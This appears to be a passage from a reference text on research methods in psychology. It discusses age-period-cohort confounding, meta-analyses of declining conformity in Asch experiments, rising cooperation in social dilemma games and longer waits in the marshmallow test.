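A cohort effect can also be defined as an interaction. If events shape the young more than the old, the effect of the year depends on a person's age. *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations* (2019) argues that it is a conceptual mistake to assume separate age, period and cohort effects that add up. On this view, researchers should ask whether the same years changed 20-year-olds more than 40-year-olds, which they can check. In the invented data, scores rose by three points at both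 ages, so there would be no cohort effect under this definition, even though one of the three histories attributes the entire rise to cohorts.

### When it matters which effect is responsible

In 2017, Twenge replied differently, writing that it might not always matter much whether a change comes from generation or time period, because "both indicate cultural change."

The sum p + c is enough for many purposes. A university deciding how many counselors to hire can use it to learn whether its students are more anxious than students were twenty years ago. The sum can also show that a psychological finding depends on when researchers collected the data, which was Gergen's original concern. It can even support a forecast, because extending the straight lines into the future gives the same predictions whichever point on the line of solutions is correct, as Fosse and Winship (2019) note in *Analyzing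 Age-Period-Cohort Data*.

The reply fails when someone wants to know what would happen if conditions changed. The 2005 students averaged 25 points. If the times stopped making people more worried after 2005, and there is no cohort effect, the students would lose 2 points through aging and average 23 at age 40. They would still average 25 at that age if there is no age effect, and 26 if there was never a period effect.

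Employers face a similar problem. Rudolph and colleagues give the example of a company that designs special policies for its younger staff. Such policies could make sense if younger staff want something different because of when they were born. But if a period effect has changed what everyone wants, the company should offer the same thing to all employees.

### Why common techniques disagree

In 2017, Costanza, Darrow and colleagues applied the three most common methods of measuring generational differences to the same data: a comparison of age groups in a single year, a cross-temporal meta-analysis, and a cross-classified hierarchical model. The hierarchical model uses individual answers from many years to estimate a deviation for each year and each cohort. According to Rudolph and colleagues' summary, a generation could score higher, lower or no different on several outcomes depending on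 the method.

This may be because a comparison within one year estimates c − a, if we read the gap between young and old as generational, while a cross-temporal meta-analysis estimates p + c. Fosse and Winship explain that the hierarchical model usually pushes the cohort slope close to zero because it treats cohort differences as random deviations around zero. There are normally more cohorts than years of testing, so a given slope requires larger deviations across cohorts than across years.

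For the invented worry scores, the three techniques would therefore give a generational change of 0.10, 0.15 and roughly 0 points per year. The estimates could even differ in direction. If a were 0.20, p were 0.10 and c were 0.05, the younger cohort would look calmer in a single-year survey but more worried in a cross-temporal meta-analysis.

Generations may still differ, but a reported difference is hard to interpret without knowing the method behind it. The National Academies' *Are Generational Categories Meaningful Distinctions for Workforce Management?* (2020) identified more than 500 articles on the subject and found that the vast majority of studies compared age groups at a single point in time. It concluded that many supposed generational differences may instead reflect people's ages or changes in work that affect everyone.

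### Following several cohorts over time

Following the same people over time adds no new equation for the slopes. In the invented data, people born in 1965 go from 22 points at age 20 to 23 points at age 40. This rise of 0.05 points per year is a + p, because they have grown older and the times have changed. But a + p is just the sum of the two quantities we already had, since (a − c) + (p + c) = a + p. Following the same people does let us compare each person with their own earlier score, which rules out a changed mix of participants as long as few people drop out.

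A cohort-sequential design, which follows several cohorts over time, reveals more about the timing of changes. Suppose researchers test people born in 1965, 1975 and 1985 every year. If all three groups' scores jump in 2001, at ages 36, 26 and 16, something about that year is the likely cause. If each group's scores jump at age 30, the cause probably has to do with turning 30. If only the people born in 1975 differ from the general pattern, and they do so at every age, that is good evidence of a cohort effect.

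Cross-temporal meta-analyses usually report a slow, steady drift, which is still ambiguous. Rudolph and colleagues say that cohort-sequential studies can separate age from cohort, and that repeated surveys of all ages can separate age from period. Each works only if the remaining effect, period in the first case and cohort in the second, has no steady trend. The Seattle Longitudinal Study, which found lower neuroticism at age 56 among later cohorts, has the same limitation, because people born later also reached 56 in later years.

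### Statistical solutions and outside assumptions

Statisticians have spent decades looking for a formula that would pick the right point on the line automatically. The sociologist Norval Glenn called this a "futile quest" in 1976. In 2005 he called it "one of the most bizarre instances in the history of science" of people repeatedly attempting the logically impossible.

Glenn was right about the purely statistical version of the search. The intrinsic estimator, a popular method, chooses the combination of effects closest to zero. Applied to the three slopes in our example, it gives about −0.02 for age, 0.07 for period and 0.08 for cohort. But there is no reason to expect people's actual slopes to be as small as possible. Fosse and Winship add that the estimates depend on details such as the number of groups and the choice of reference category. Bayesian methods, which combine the data with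 prior assumptions, face the same identification problem as conventional ones, according to *Methodological insights in Bayesian Age-Period-Cohort analysis* (2025). *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023) reports bias when Bayesian methods use regularization, a technique that favors small or smooth effects.

Knowledge from outside the data can identify the effects. The simplest approach is to fix one slope. In a 2014 study of mental health, Bell assumed no period trend, and the estimated pattern over the life course changed from a U-shape, with a low point in midlife, to a more continuous decline. Researchers can also assume that two neighboring groups have equal effects, as Mason and Smith did for tuberculosis at ages 5–9 and 10–14. This assumption fixes all three slopes, so even a small error in it can greatly distort the results.

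In 2008, Winship and Harding proposed another approach, which uses measured causes in place of the calendar year. If unemployment and a few other conditions accounted for the entire period effect, researchers could measure those conditions and then estimate the age and cohort slopes. This requires a complete list of causes for at least one of the three effects, and few psychologists would claim to know everything that made people worry in a particular year.

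Weaker assumptions can narrow the range of possible answers without reducing it to one. Suppose that people don't become more worried with age and that later cohorts aren't calmer than earlier ones. In the example, a − c is −0.10, so c must be between 0 and 0.10, and p between 0.05 and 0.15. At least a third of the rise among students would then be a period effect. Winship and Fosse claim in *Age-Period-Cohort Analysis* that their methods let researchers reach substantial conclusions from explicit and plausible assumptions, and they invite others to test that claim.

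We needed the 40-year-olds' scores to calculate these bounds. With only the students' scores, we would know that p + c is 0.15 but nothing about a − c. Even if we assumed that neither p nor c is negative, generational differences could then account for anywhere from none to all of the rise.

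## Did conformity in the Asch experiment decline?

Psychologists have been repeating Solomon Asch's experiment on group pressure for about seventy years. Some suspect that participants conformed so often in the early 1950s because Americans of the McCarthy era were unusually afraid to stand out. If so, conformity should have declined since then.

In the experiment, a student joins a group for what looks like a test of eyesight. The experimenter shows the group a standard line and three comparison lines, and they take turns saying aloud which comparison line is as long as the standard. The student answers at or near the end. He doesn't know that the others are confederates, actors who have agreed on their answers beforehand.

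The main version of the experiment, from Asch's *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956), has 18 trials. The confederates answer correctly on six of them and all choose the same wrong line on the other 12, which are called the critical trials. The standard line is 2 to 10 inches long, and the wrong line differs from it by 0.75 to 1.75 inches, so the right answer is easy to see.

In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) reported that people who judged the lines alone made errors less than 1 percent of the time. When he tested 123 male students from three colleges against a majority that gave wrong answers, they went along with it on 36.8 percent of critical trials. Participants varied widely, and about a quarter never conformed, according to Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment*.

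People make almost no errors without group pressure, so the error rate under pressure nearly equals the experimental effect. Comparing effects does little to control for changes in procedure in this experiment, because the confederates are the treatment. If later researchers hired less convincing actors, the effect would shrink.

### Replications that disagreed

By the early 1990s, different psychologists had claimed that conformity was falling, rising, fluctuating or staying the same. Bond and Smith (1996) reviewed these claims in *Culture and Conformity* before combining the studies in a meta-analysis.

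Perrin and Spencer failed to replicate Asch's result around 1980, finding almost no conformity among British students. They called the result a "child of its time" and argued that universities now encouraged individuality and questioning of the status quo. But they also found much more conformity among unemployed West Indians in Britain than among white students. Psychology Rocks' *Studies of conformity* (2019), a teaching handout, reports that young offenders conformed about as much as Asch's students when the confederates were probation officers. These groups all lived in Britain at about the same time, so the date can't be the main reason the students resisted.

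Larsen ran the experiment three times in the United States. In a study published in 1974, men conformed less than Asch's students, which Larsen attributed to the questioning attitude of the Vietnam era. Conformity was higher in 1979, and he attributed the rise to a decline in student activism and more concern with careers. It was somewhat lower in 1988, and he suggested that protest might be returning. However, the 1979 study also differed from Asch's in the size of the majority and the gender of the participants, and either difference could have affected the result regardless of the political climate.

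Studies of students in Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal, and two more in Britain, all found reasonably high conformity, comparable to Asch's, rather than the collapse that Perrin and Spencer reported. Nicholson, Cole and Rocklin, however, found a low level among British students in 1985, and thought the Falklands war might have made Britain more cohesive since Perrin and Spencer's study. Their American sample conformed slightly more than the British one, but the difference was not statistically significant. In Canada, Lalancette and Standing found no conformity in 1990 using a variant of the experiment.

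Lamb and Alsifaki (1980) expected conformity to rise steadily, based on the sociologist David Riesman's theory that modern industrial societies produce more "other-directed" people, who take their cues from their peers. Their participants did conform more than either Asch's or Larsen's.

It is hard to learn much from these explanations. Each researcher compared a new result with one or two famous older ones, then looked for a historical event that could explain the difference. None of the researchers measured the attitudes that were supposed to have changed.

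Some of the differences may also be due to chance. Bond and Smith calculate that the 95 percent confidence interval around the error rate in Asch's 1952 report extends 10 percentage points in each direction. Later experiments were often no more precise. Experiments in the meta-analysis had an average of 35 people, and its averages imply that individual error rates have a standard deviation of about 27 points. By this reference's calculation, the difference between two such experiments has a margin of error of about 13 points, so differences of that size can occur by chance, without any effect of Vietnam or careers.

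Perrin and Spencer's near-zero result is too far below 37 percent to be due to chance. But it probably didn't reflect a general change by 1980, because the other European studies of that decade didn't find one.

### Bond and Smith's meta-analysis

Bond and Smith found 133 experiments in 68 reports, with 4,627 participants in total. Of these experiments, 97 took place in the United States and the rest in 16 other countries. Every experiment used Asch's line task and put one adult against a unanimous majority of at least two people who were also present.

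They included two kinds of experiment. In 94, the participant sat face to face with confederates, as in Asch's. The other 39 used a method that Richard Crutchfield introduced in 1955, which needs no confederates. Each participant sits in a separate booth, and the experimenter gives them false information about the others' answers.

For each experiment, Bond and Smith calculated an effect size, d, by taking the average number of errors under group pressure, subtracting the average for people judging alone, and dividing by the standard deviation under group pressure. This d compares two groups in the same experiment, whereas the d in a cross-temporal meta-analysis compares two years. Suppose people under group pressure make an average of 3.5 errors on 12 critical trials, with a standard deviation of 3.3, and people judging alone make none. Then d is 3.5/3.3, or about 1.06, the same as the unweighted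 average across all 133 experiments.

Bond and Smith found an average effect of 0.92, both overall and in the United States, when they gave more weight to the more precise experiments. Participants conformed on an average of 29 percent of critical trials, and this figure ranged from 0 to 60 percent across experiments.

Conformity averaged 25 percent in the strict replications, which used face-to-face confederates and the same lines as Asch's 1956 study. Asch's 37 percent is therefore a poor baseline. A modern researcher who finds 25 percent may conclude that conformity has fallen by a third since the 1950s, even though that result is typical of strict replications.

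To look for a trend, Bond and Smith regressed the effects of the 97 American experiments on the year of the study, the same basic calculation that Twenge applied a year later to average questionnaire scores. With date as the only predictor, the slope was −0.004 standard deviations per year and was not statistically significant. When they controlled for the experimental procedure and the percentage of women, the slope doubled to −0.008 (p < .01).

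Over 40 years, a slope of −0.008 adds up to a fall of 0.32 standard deviations, about a third of the average effect. With a standard deviation of 27 points, that is roughly 9 percentage points, for example from 37 to 28 percent. Without the controls, the fall would be about 4 points. Even the larger estimate is too small to account for Perrin and Spencer's near-zero result, because it implies a fall of only about 5 points between the mid-1950s and 1980.

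### Why the controls strengthen the trend

Controlling for other features of the studies strengthened the downward trend, because later American studies differed from earlier ones in ways that raise conformity.

Later studies tested a higher proportion of women, and women conformed more than men in these experiments (average effects of 1.04 and 0.85). The gap was similar in 17 experiments that tested both sexes, so it probably isn't due to differences between laboratories. If the share of women in the samples rose from 20 to 50 percent, this alone would raise the average effect by about 0.06 and hide part of any decline.

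The confederates' mistakes also became smaller. People conform more when the wrong line is close to the right one, so this change in procedure would have raised conformity too.

The published correlations show that these two changes explain essentially all of the strengthening of the trend when controls are added. The standardized slope for date is −0.11 alone and −0.19 with controls, a gap of 0.08. The year of a study correlates at .22 with its percentage of women, which has a standardized slope of 0.29, and multiplying the two gives 0.06. For the size of the confederates' mistake, the correlation with year and the slope are both −0.17, which gives 0.03. The remaining controls contribute very little in total.

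The controlled slope is the better estimate of whether people changed, but an unrecorded change in procedure, which it cannot adjust for, could still hide a decline or produce a false one.

### How firm the American trend is

Bond and Smith tested whether the results of the American experiments varied more than their model and chance could explain. If sampling error were the only source of the remaining variation, the test statistic should have been about 88, but it was 187. The experiments therefore also differed for reasons that neither the date nor the controls captured.

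This matters for the trend because the p-value for date appears to assume that chance is the only source of scatter. On that assumption, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 40-year change runs from roughly −0.55 to −0.09. If we widen it to match the scatter the model left unexplained, it runs from about −0.66 to 0.02, so the trend narrowly misses statistical significance. We estimated both intervals ourselves from the published coefficients.

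The best evidence against dismissing the trend comes from the studies closest to Asch's. When Bond and Smith kept only the American experiments that used his 1956 lines, or slightly modified ones, their model passed the test of fit. They report that date and most of the other variables were related to conformity as before. In a separate analysis of experiments from several countries that used these lines, date predicted conformity better than any feature of the procedure after they removed four outliers. Dropping outliers always improves a model's fit, but these results suggest that the decline isn't just a product of loosely matched studies.

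They also checked for a curved trend, since Larsen had proposed that conformity fell in the late 1960s and early 1970s and then recovered. Adding a curve to the model made almost no difference, reducing the test statistic from 186.57 to 186.49. This is evidence against a simple fall and recovery. It is weaker evidence against the pattern across all three of Larsen's results, which go down, up and down again, because the curve they added can only bend once.

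There were also few late studies that could have shown a recovery. The median publication year of the 133 experiments was 1968, so half appeared within about 17 years of Asch's first report and the rest were spread over the next quarter of a century. The straight line therefore depends heavily on studies from the 1950s and 1960s, and the figure of −0.32 assumes that the same decline continued through later decades, which had much less data.

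Two other problems are harder to assess. Bond and Smith treated several experiments from the same report as independent, which probably makes the trend look more precise than it is. Publication bias could also have changed over time. A failure to replicate Asch would have been hard to publish in 1955, but by 1980 it was interesting. The meta-analysis includes doctoral dissertations, which should reduce this problem, since students usually submit them whatever they find.

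### The date effect in a later analysis

Nine years later, Bond returned to the same literature in *Group Size and Conformity* (2005) to study how conformity depends on the size of the majority. He used 125 experiments, nearly all from the earlier meta-analysis, and included date as a control. The slope for date was 0.001 per year, which is slightly positive and not statistically significant. Bond gives this figure in a note beneath a table and doesn't discuss it.

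The table compares the estimates. The two international analyses also control for a country's cultural values, using scores from surveys by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The 40-year figures were calculated for this reference by multiplication.

| Analysis | Experiments | Slope per year | Change over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond and Smith, U.S., date alone | 97 | −0.004, not significant | −0.16 |
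| Bond and Smith, U.S., with controls | 97 | −0.008, p < .01 | −0.32 |
| Bond and Smith, international, with controls and cultural values | 129 | −0.006, p < .05 | −0.24 |
| Bond, international, with controls and cultural values | 125 | 0.001, not significant | 0.04 |

The two international analyses are the fairest comparison because they cover the same 13 countries and mostly the same experiments. When Bond added four experiments with a "majority" of one and let the effect of majority size depend on the procedure and on whether participants answered publicly, the decline disappeared. This result can't overturn the American finding, because Bond wasn't trying to estimate a trend and the result doesn't isolate the United States. But it shows that the date effect is sensitive to fairly ordinary choices about which studies and controls to include.

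Neither analysis covers recent decades. Bond searched a major psychology database for 1993 to 2003 and found no new experiments that met the criteria. Capuano and Chekroun (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*, reviewed 48 articles from 2004 onward and found that people still conform in many settings. They call for comprehensive new meta-analyses. No one appears to have re-tested the date effect since Bond.

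### Replications since 2000

The most informative recent replication of the Asch experiment is Franzen and Mader's *The power of social influence* (2023), which tested students at the University of Bern in Switzerland in the spring of 2021. Each participant sat with five confederates and judged ten sets of lines, six of which were critical trials. Half the participants received only a fixed fee, while the others also earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer.

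Participants without the bonus conformed on 33 percent of critical trials, and those with it on 25 percent. The small payment for accuracy reduced conformity by 8 percentage points, about as much as the estimated American decline over 40 years. Only the group without the bonus is comparable with Asch's students, who also had no money at stake.

Franzen and Mader also summarize several other recent studies.

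| Study | People under group pressure | Error rate on critical trials |
|---|---|---|
| Asch, United States, 1950s | 123 men | 36.8% |
| Takano and Sogon, Japan | 40 men | 25% |
| Ušto and colleagues, Bosnia and Herzegovina, 2019 | 95 men and women | 35.4% |
| Franzen and Mader, Switzerland, no bonus | 99 men and women | 33% |
| Franzen and Mader, Switzerland, bonus | 103 men and women | 25% |

FORRT's *Studies of independence and conformity*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the Bosnian and Swiss studies as successful. Group pressure clearly still changed people's answers in both studies, but a replication can succeed in this sense even if the effect is much smaller than it used to be.

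Franzen and Mader call their 33 percent a perfect replication of Asch's figure because the difference was not statistically significant. Their reported statistics suggest that they compared the averages of their six critical trials with those of Asch's 12, a comparison that could easily miss a moderate change. If we compare participants instead of trials, and assume a standard deviation of 27 points in both studies, the difference is 4 points with a margin of error of about 7. Conformity in Bern could have been anywhere from about 11 points lower than in Asch's study to 3 points higher.

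The Swiss sample was also 61 percent female, while Asch tested only men. Based on Bond and Smith's slope for gender, an all-male sample in Bern might have conformed about 3 percentage points less. Conformity also varied with the difficulty of the lines, from 10 percent on one critical trial to 47 percent on another, so a different choice of lines could easily have moved the average by several points.

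Even with these uncertainties, the new results are hard to reconcile with a decline everywhere. If Asch's 37 percent had fallen at the American rate for 70 years, it would have been about 22 percent in 2021. The Bosnian and Swiss results are both more than 10 points higher.

The results from Bern and Bosnia can't rule out a decline in the United States, however, because nobody ran the same experiment in either place in 1955. Swiss students might have conformed on half the trials then, in which case 33 percent would be a large fall, or they might always have conformed on a third. Comparing American students in the 1950s with Swiss students in 2021 mixes differences between countries with changes over time. Separating the two would require an early result from Switzerland or a recent one from the United States.

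### Changed values

The usual explanation for the American decline, if it is real, is that people came to value independence more. Bond and Smith found less conformity in countries with individualistic values than in countries that put more emphasis on the group, and they suggest that rising individualism could explain the trend. This is plausible, but a difference between countries doesn't show what caused a change within one of them. Their value scores came from surveys of people who weren't in the experiments, and they applied the same scores to experiments spanning nearly 40 years, so they had no measure of whether American participants in 1985 were more individualistic than those in 1955.

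People can also give the same answer for different reasons. Bond and Smith point out that in some cultures, agreeing in public while privately disagreeing may be a form of tact. Perhaps some of Asch's students were being polite, and later students saw less reason to be. That would be a change in behavior, but it wouldn't mean people had become better at trusting their own eyes.

### Suspicion

Later participants may also have been more likely to realize that the others were acting, which would have made it easier to disagree with them. Students who had read about Asch in a textbook would be an extreme case. Bond and Smith name suspicion as a likely source of differences between studies, but they could not control for it.

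Suspicion among a minority of participants could account for the entire estimated decline. If nobody in 1955 saw through the deception, and a quarter of participants in 1995 saw through it and answered correctly, the error rate would fall from 37 percent to 28 percent without any change in how people respond to a group they believe is genuine. Suspicion could also raise the error rate, since some participants might play along to please the experimenter.

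Suspicion doesn't seem to have been a big problem in Bern. When Franzen and Mader asked participants what the experiment was about, only three of 210 recognized Asch's experiment or suspected that the others were confederates. Another 24 said it was about group pressure or conformity, and excluding them barely changed the results. People may not admit that they saw through a trick, so these numbers are probably too low. Still, suspicion would have to be far more common than this to account for a 9-point decline.

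Mori and Arai (2010) avoided the problem by using no confederates. According to Franzen and Mader, the participants wore polarized glasses that made people see different lines in the same presentation. The majority gave wrong answers sincerely, so there was no bad acting to notice. The women in the minority conformed at a rate similar to Asch's participants, while the men didn't conform. But the minority included only 16 women and 10 men. Adetula, Adetula and colleagues report 104 participants in total in *Conformity*, so about three quarters were in the majority.

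Ten men are too few to show that Japanese men have stopped conforming, particularly since Takano and Sogon found an error rate of 25 percent among 40 of them. The result for women is more useful because it suggests that conformity doesn't depend on a convincing performance by actors. However, Fujita and Mori used the same glasses technique in a later study and reported that some participants might have noticed the trick.

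### Changed procedure

Bond and Smith controlled for the differences in procedure they could code, such as the size of the majority and whether it was face to face with the participant. But their model fit much better when they kept only the studies that used Asch's lines. They suspect that researchers who used different materials also made other changes that they didn't report.

In 1984, Williams and Sogon found that Japanese students conformed much more when the majority were their friends than when they were strangers. If early American experiments recruited groups from small colleges where many students knew one another, and later ones recruited strangers from large universities, conformity might have fallen for that reason. Bond and Smith found little difference between friends and strangers in the American studies, but only 10 of the 133 experiments used friends or acquaintances, and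 another 30 gave too little information to tell.

Even the size of the majority in Asch's own experiments is uncertain. Bond notes that Asch variously described the majority in his main experiments as seven people, eight, six to eight, and seven to nine with occasional groups of five or six. Asch gave his largest majority as 16 people in one report, but as 10 to 15 when he reprinted the report a year later. Bond guesses that Asch had difficulty getting enough confederates into the room.

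A new American study could separate some of these explanations. Researchers could use Asch's 1956 lines at several colleges, measure participants' individualism beforehand, and randomly assign them to face either confederates or a sincere majority wearing polarized glasses. If participants conformed more with the sincere majority than with the confederates, that would suggest that suspicion lowers conformity in the confederate version. If conformity were low in both groups, changed values would be a more plausible explanation, especially if the most individualistic students resisted the most. Nobody can retest the students of 1955, though, so part of any remaining difference might come from details of the original sessions that Asch never recorded.

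## Cooperation and children's waiting time: trends in observed behavior

Many people expect Americans to have become less cooperative over the decades, and children less patient. Psychologists can check both beliefs against long series of experiments, one in which strangers play games where they can help or exploit each other, and another in which a child sits alone with a treat. Like Asch's experiment, both record what people do, not how they describe themselves.

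### Games between strangers

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. For example, each might get $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player might get $5 and the other nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, yet two cooperators do better than two defectors.

A public goods dilemma creates the same conflict in a group. Suppose four people receive $10 each and can put any part of it into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. Each dollar contributed returns only 50 cents to the person who gave it. But if everyone contributes everything, they each leave with $20, compared with $10 if no one contributes. Researchers call both games social dilemmas.

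Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues (2022), in *Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?*, combined 511 American studies of these games from 1956 to 2017, with 660 samples and 63,342 participants. They took the studies from *The Cooperation Databank*, a collection of social dilemma research. For each sample, they recorded the share of cooperative choices or, in games where players could give part of their money, the average share players gave.

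*Study Shows Cooperation Among Strangers Is Increasing* (Walters, 2022) reports a slight increase in cooperation, although some had predicted a decline. The estimated cooperation rate rose from 38 percent in 1956 to 46 percent in 2017, after adjusting for differences in the games. In an all-or-nothing game, individual choices have a standard deviation of about 0.49, so a rise of 0.08 is a standardized change of roughly 0.16. That is about half the change in the 2008 narcissism analysis and a sixth of the rise in anxiety.

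The calculation uses log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the cooperation rate to the defection rate, because a straight line through percentages could run below 0 or above 100. The log odds rise by 0.005 per year, or about 0.3 over 61 years. In one version of the full model, the 95 percent confidence interval for the yearly rise is 0.001 to 0.009. From a starting cooperation rate of 38 percent, that interval corresponds to an increase of about 1 to 14 percentage points over the 61 years.

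### How the experiments changed

The games themselves changed over the six decades. One important feature is the K index, which measures how well cooperation pays. K is the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, divided by the gap between the best and worst payoffs. In the invented game above, it is (3 − 1)/(5 − 0), or 0.4. The table uses figures from the *Supplementary Materials for Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?*

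| Feature of the study | Correlation with year | Effect on cooperation (log odds) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of men | −.25 | −0.004, not significant |
| Repeated rounds instead of one | −.25 | −0.13, not significant |
| K index | −.15 | 0.44 per unit |
| Players can communicate | −.12 | 0.54 |
| Players face rewards or punishments | .15 | 0.39 |

Later experimenters let players talk less often and used games with a lower K index, which should have reduced cooperation. They also used rewards and punishments more often, which should have increased it. These changes largely offset one another, so controlling for them only changes the slope from 0.006 to 0.005. In Bond and Smith's conformity data, similar controls doubled the trend.

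Letting players communicate, an ordinary design choice, would raise a cooperation rate of 42 percent to about 55 percent, which is a bigger change than the entire rise over time. Even among samples with the same recorded features, about a third would have true cooperation rates below 28 percent or above 57 percent (this reference's calculation from the published variances). The year alone explains only 2 percent of the variation among samples.

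It is also unclear when the rise happened. Yuan and colleagues fitted a flexible curve and describe cooperation as rising from 1968 to 1999 and then staying level. With a more flexible curve, they found no significant change in any period. Both readings are doubtful, because the coefficients of such curves usually don't equal slopes in particular periods. Still, the two fits show no clear evidence of a bend in the trend.

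A narrower comparison gives a weaker trend. In *The belief in a decline in cooperation in the USA and China*, Liu, Spadaro and colleagues (2026) used only the databank's two-option prisoner's dilemmas that strangers played once. The American cooperation rate in these games was 51 percent around 1960, 46 percent around 1970 and 53 percent around 2020. The researchers needed these figures to reward survey participants for accurate guesses, not to test for a trend. The 1960 figure comes from just six studies. If those studies vary as much as the full set, its margin of error is about 13 points, so this comparison is consistent with both the estimated rise and no rise.

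### What might have caused the rise

Yuan and colleagues also compared cooperation with social conditions five and ten years earlier. Cooperation was higher after periods when income inequality, national wealth and urbanization were greater and more people lived alone. Spadaro, one of the researchers, suggested in a VU Amsterdam announcement that individualism may help people develop trust in strangers.

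These correlations have the same weakness as Twenge's correlations between anxiety and divorce rates, because inequality, wealth and urbanization each correlate at .98 with the year. The researchers therefore averaged the results for each year, removed the straight-line trend from cooperation and from each social indicator, and checked whether the remaining ups and downs matched. If inequality promoted cooperation, years with unusually high inequality for their place in the trend should also have had unusually high cooperation. None of the ten indicators they tested this way was significantly related to cooperation, and the estimate for inequality was slightly negative. Comparing changes from one year to the next gave the same result.

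They left these tests out of the main paper because the method reduces 660 results to 62 yearly values and ignores differences in sample size and game design. Removing the trends could also hide a cause that works slowly over decades. These are reasons to distrust the null result, but they don't make the original correlations better evidence of causes.

A simpler explanation is that the stakes shrank. A dollar bought about eight times as much in 1960 as in 2017, so if experimenters didn't raise payoffs along with prices, a student in 2017 gave up less by cooperating with a stranger who might defect. Cooperation did not differ significantly between samples that played for money and samples that played for imaginary payoffs, which is some evidence against this explanation, but that comparison doesn't test the effect of the amount. Researchers could convert every payoff into hours of work at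 a typical student wage and add it to the regression. They could also randomly assign today's students to play the same game at different stakes. If a large cut in the stakes barely changed cooperation, shrinking stakes would not explain the trend.

Cooperation among strangers may have risen in China as well as the United States. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Changes in Cooperation Among Strangers in Chinese Society*, analyzed 254 Chinese studies from 1999 to 2019, with 29,249 participants. They estimated that cooperation rose from 33 to 45 percent with controls, or from 44 to 53 percent without them. With controls, the rise is nearly five times as steep as the American one. They point to China's faster modernization, but also note that Chinese students increasingly encounter official messages about cooperation, and that many participants study social sciences, whose textbooks discuss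 the benefits of helping others. So students might have learned what researchers hope to see in a cooperation game without becoming more helpful elsewhere.

### Waiting for the second marshmallow

In the marshmallow test, which the psychologist Walter Mischel made famous, an experimenter offers a child a choice between one treat now and two later. The child then waits alone with the treat, usually for up to about ten minutes. The score is the time until the child gives in.

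Protzko (2020), in *Kids These Days!*, examined 50 years of results and found that children had become better at waiting, contrary to theories that technology and a culture of instant gratification would make them worse. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports a gain of about one minute per decade, or about 5 minutes over the whole period, which is a lot for a test of this length. Most child development experts in a survey had expected today's children to do worse. An earlier comparison, described in Quartz's *The instant gratification generation has more patience than kids from the ’60s*, had also found that children tested more recently waited longer.

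One proposed explanation for the longer waits is a composition effect. Science News' *Kids today are waiting longer than ever in the classic marshmallow test* describes 918 children who took the test in the mid-1990s. Those whose mothers had college degrees waited almost 5.4 minutes on average, and the others waited almost 4. More mothers have degrees now, which should have raised the average wait.

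But this can explain only a small part of a five-minute gain. If the share of mothers with degrees rose from 10 to 40 percent, a gap of 1.4 minutes between the groups would raise the average by 0.3 × 1.4, or 0.42 minutes. Even a rise from 0 to 100 percent would add only 1.4 minutes. The gap could be larger in studies with a longer maximum wait, but it would have to be several times larger to account for the trend.

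Changes in the mix of children tested may even have hidden part of the rise in waiting time. Mischel and his colleagues recruited 56 children from a nursery school at Stanford University for an experiment published in 1972, according to Simply Psychology's *Marshmallow Test*. Many of these children presumably had highly educated parents. Later researchers tested larger and more diverse groups, including many children from poorer homes, who may wait less.

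Differences in procedure are harder to rule out. The Stanford experimenters spent a few days playing with the children before the test, which may have made their promise of a second treat more believable. They also varied what children could do or think about while waiting, so combining results from different versions of the test could create a trend or hide one.

The average waiting time also depends on the maximum wait a study allows. Suppose half the children give in after 2 minutes and the other half would wait indefinitely. The average is 6 minutes if the experimenter returns after 10, and 8.5 minutes if the experimenter returns after 15. Comparisons across decades could avoid this problem by using the share of children still waiting at a fixed time, such as five minutes.

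Treats may also have become less tempting. A child who eats sweets every day might find it easier to leave a marshmallow alone than a child in 1970 who rarely had one. The effect could also go the other way, since a child who doesn't much want a marshmallow has little reason to wait for two. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers could ask parents what their children usually eat, then randomly give each child either a familiar treat or an equally well-liked one that the child seldom gets. If children waited several minutes longer for the familiar treat, easier access to sweets could explain much of the trend, but it probably couldn't if both groups waited equally long.

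Waiting longer is a real change in behavior, but it might not mean that children have more self-control in general. Michaelson and Munakata (2020) describe the task as a measure of the ability to delay gratification that predicts important outcomes throughout life. But Science News reports little evidence of a link between waiting and achievement at age 15 among children tested in the 1990s, after researchers accounted for early verbal, mathematical and other mental abilities. Perhaps children got better at distracting themselves, or more of them had been to preschool and were used to following an unfamiliar adult's rules. Either could help children wait during the test without making them more patient at home.

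### What behavior adds to self-report

Two possible explanations for changes in questionnaire answers do not apply to changes in observed behavior. A student in 2017 might understand the word "helpful" differently from a student in 1960, or feel freer to boast about being helpful, but neither difference would alter the student's choice in a prisoner's dilemma.

Behavioral tests still depend on wording, because participants have to understand the instructions. Cone and Rand (2014), in *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas*, found that making people decide quickly increased cooperation when the instructions presented a public goods game as a competition, but not under the standard cooperative description. A gradual change in how experimenters introduce the game could therefore change the results even if the payoffs stayed the same. Participants also know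 that a researcher will see their choices, so a growing wish to look generous could raise cooperation.

Participants may also have become more familiar with experiments, but this might have worked against the observed rise in cooperation. Cone and Rand point out that selfishness is usually more rewarding in laboratory games than in daily life. If experienced participants have learned this and now make up a larger share of samples, cooperation should have fallen.

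The case for measuring behavior is strongest where behavior and survey answers disagree. Americans' reported trust in other people fell between 1976 and 2017 (the correlation between trust and year was −.76). Anyone using trust as a stand-in for cooperation would have concluded that cooperation was declining too, but the experiments showed no such decline. Both trends could be real, since trust is an expectation about other people and cooperation is a behavior, but the experiments show that we can't infer one from the other.

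People's beliefs about the past are even less reliable as a record of change. Liu and colleagues asked 628 Americans and 449 Chinese adults to estimate how many people would have cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma in various years between 1960 and 2030. The Americans' average guess for 1960 was 53 percent, close to the measured 51 percent. But they believed cooperation had fallen since then, and their guesses for the years since 2000 were below the measured rates. These answers all came from a single survey, so they can't show how expectations changed over time.

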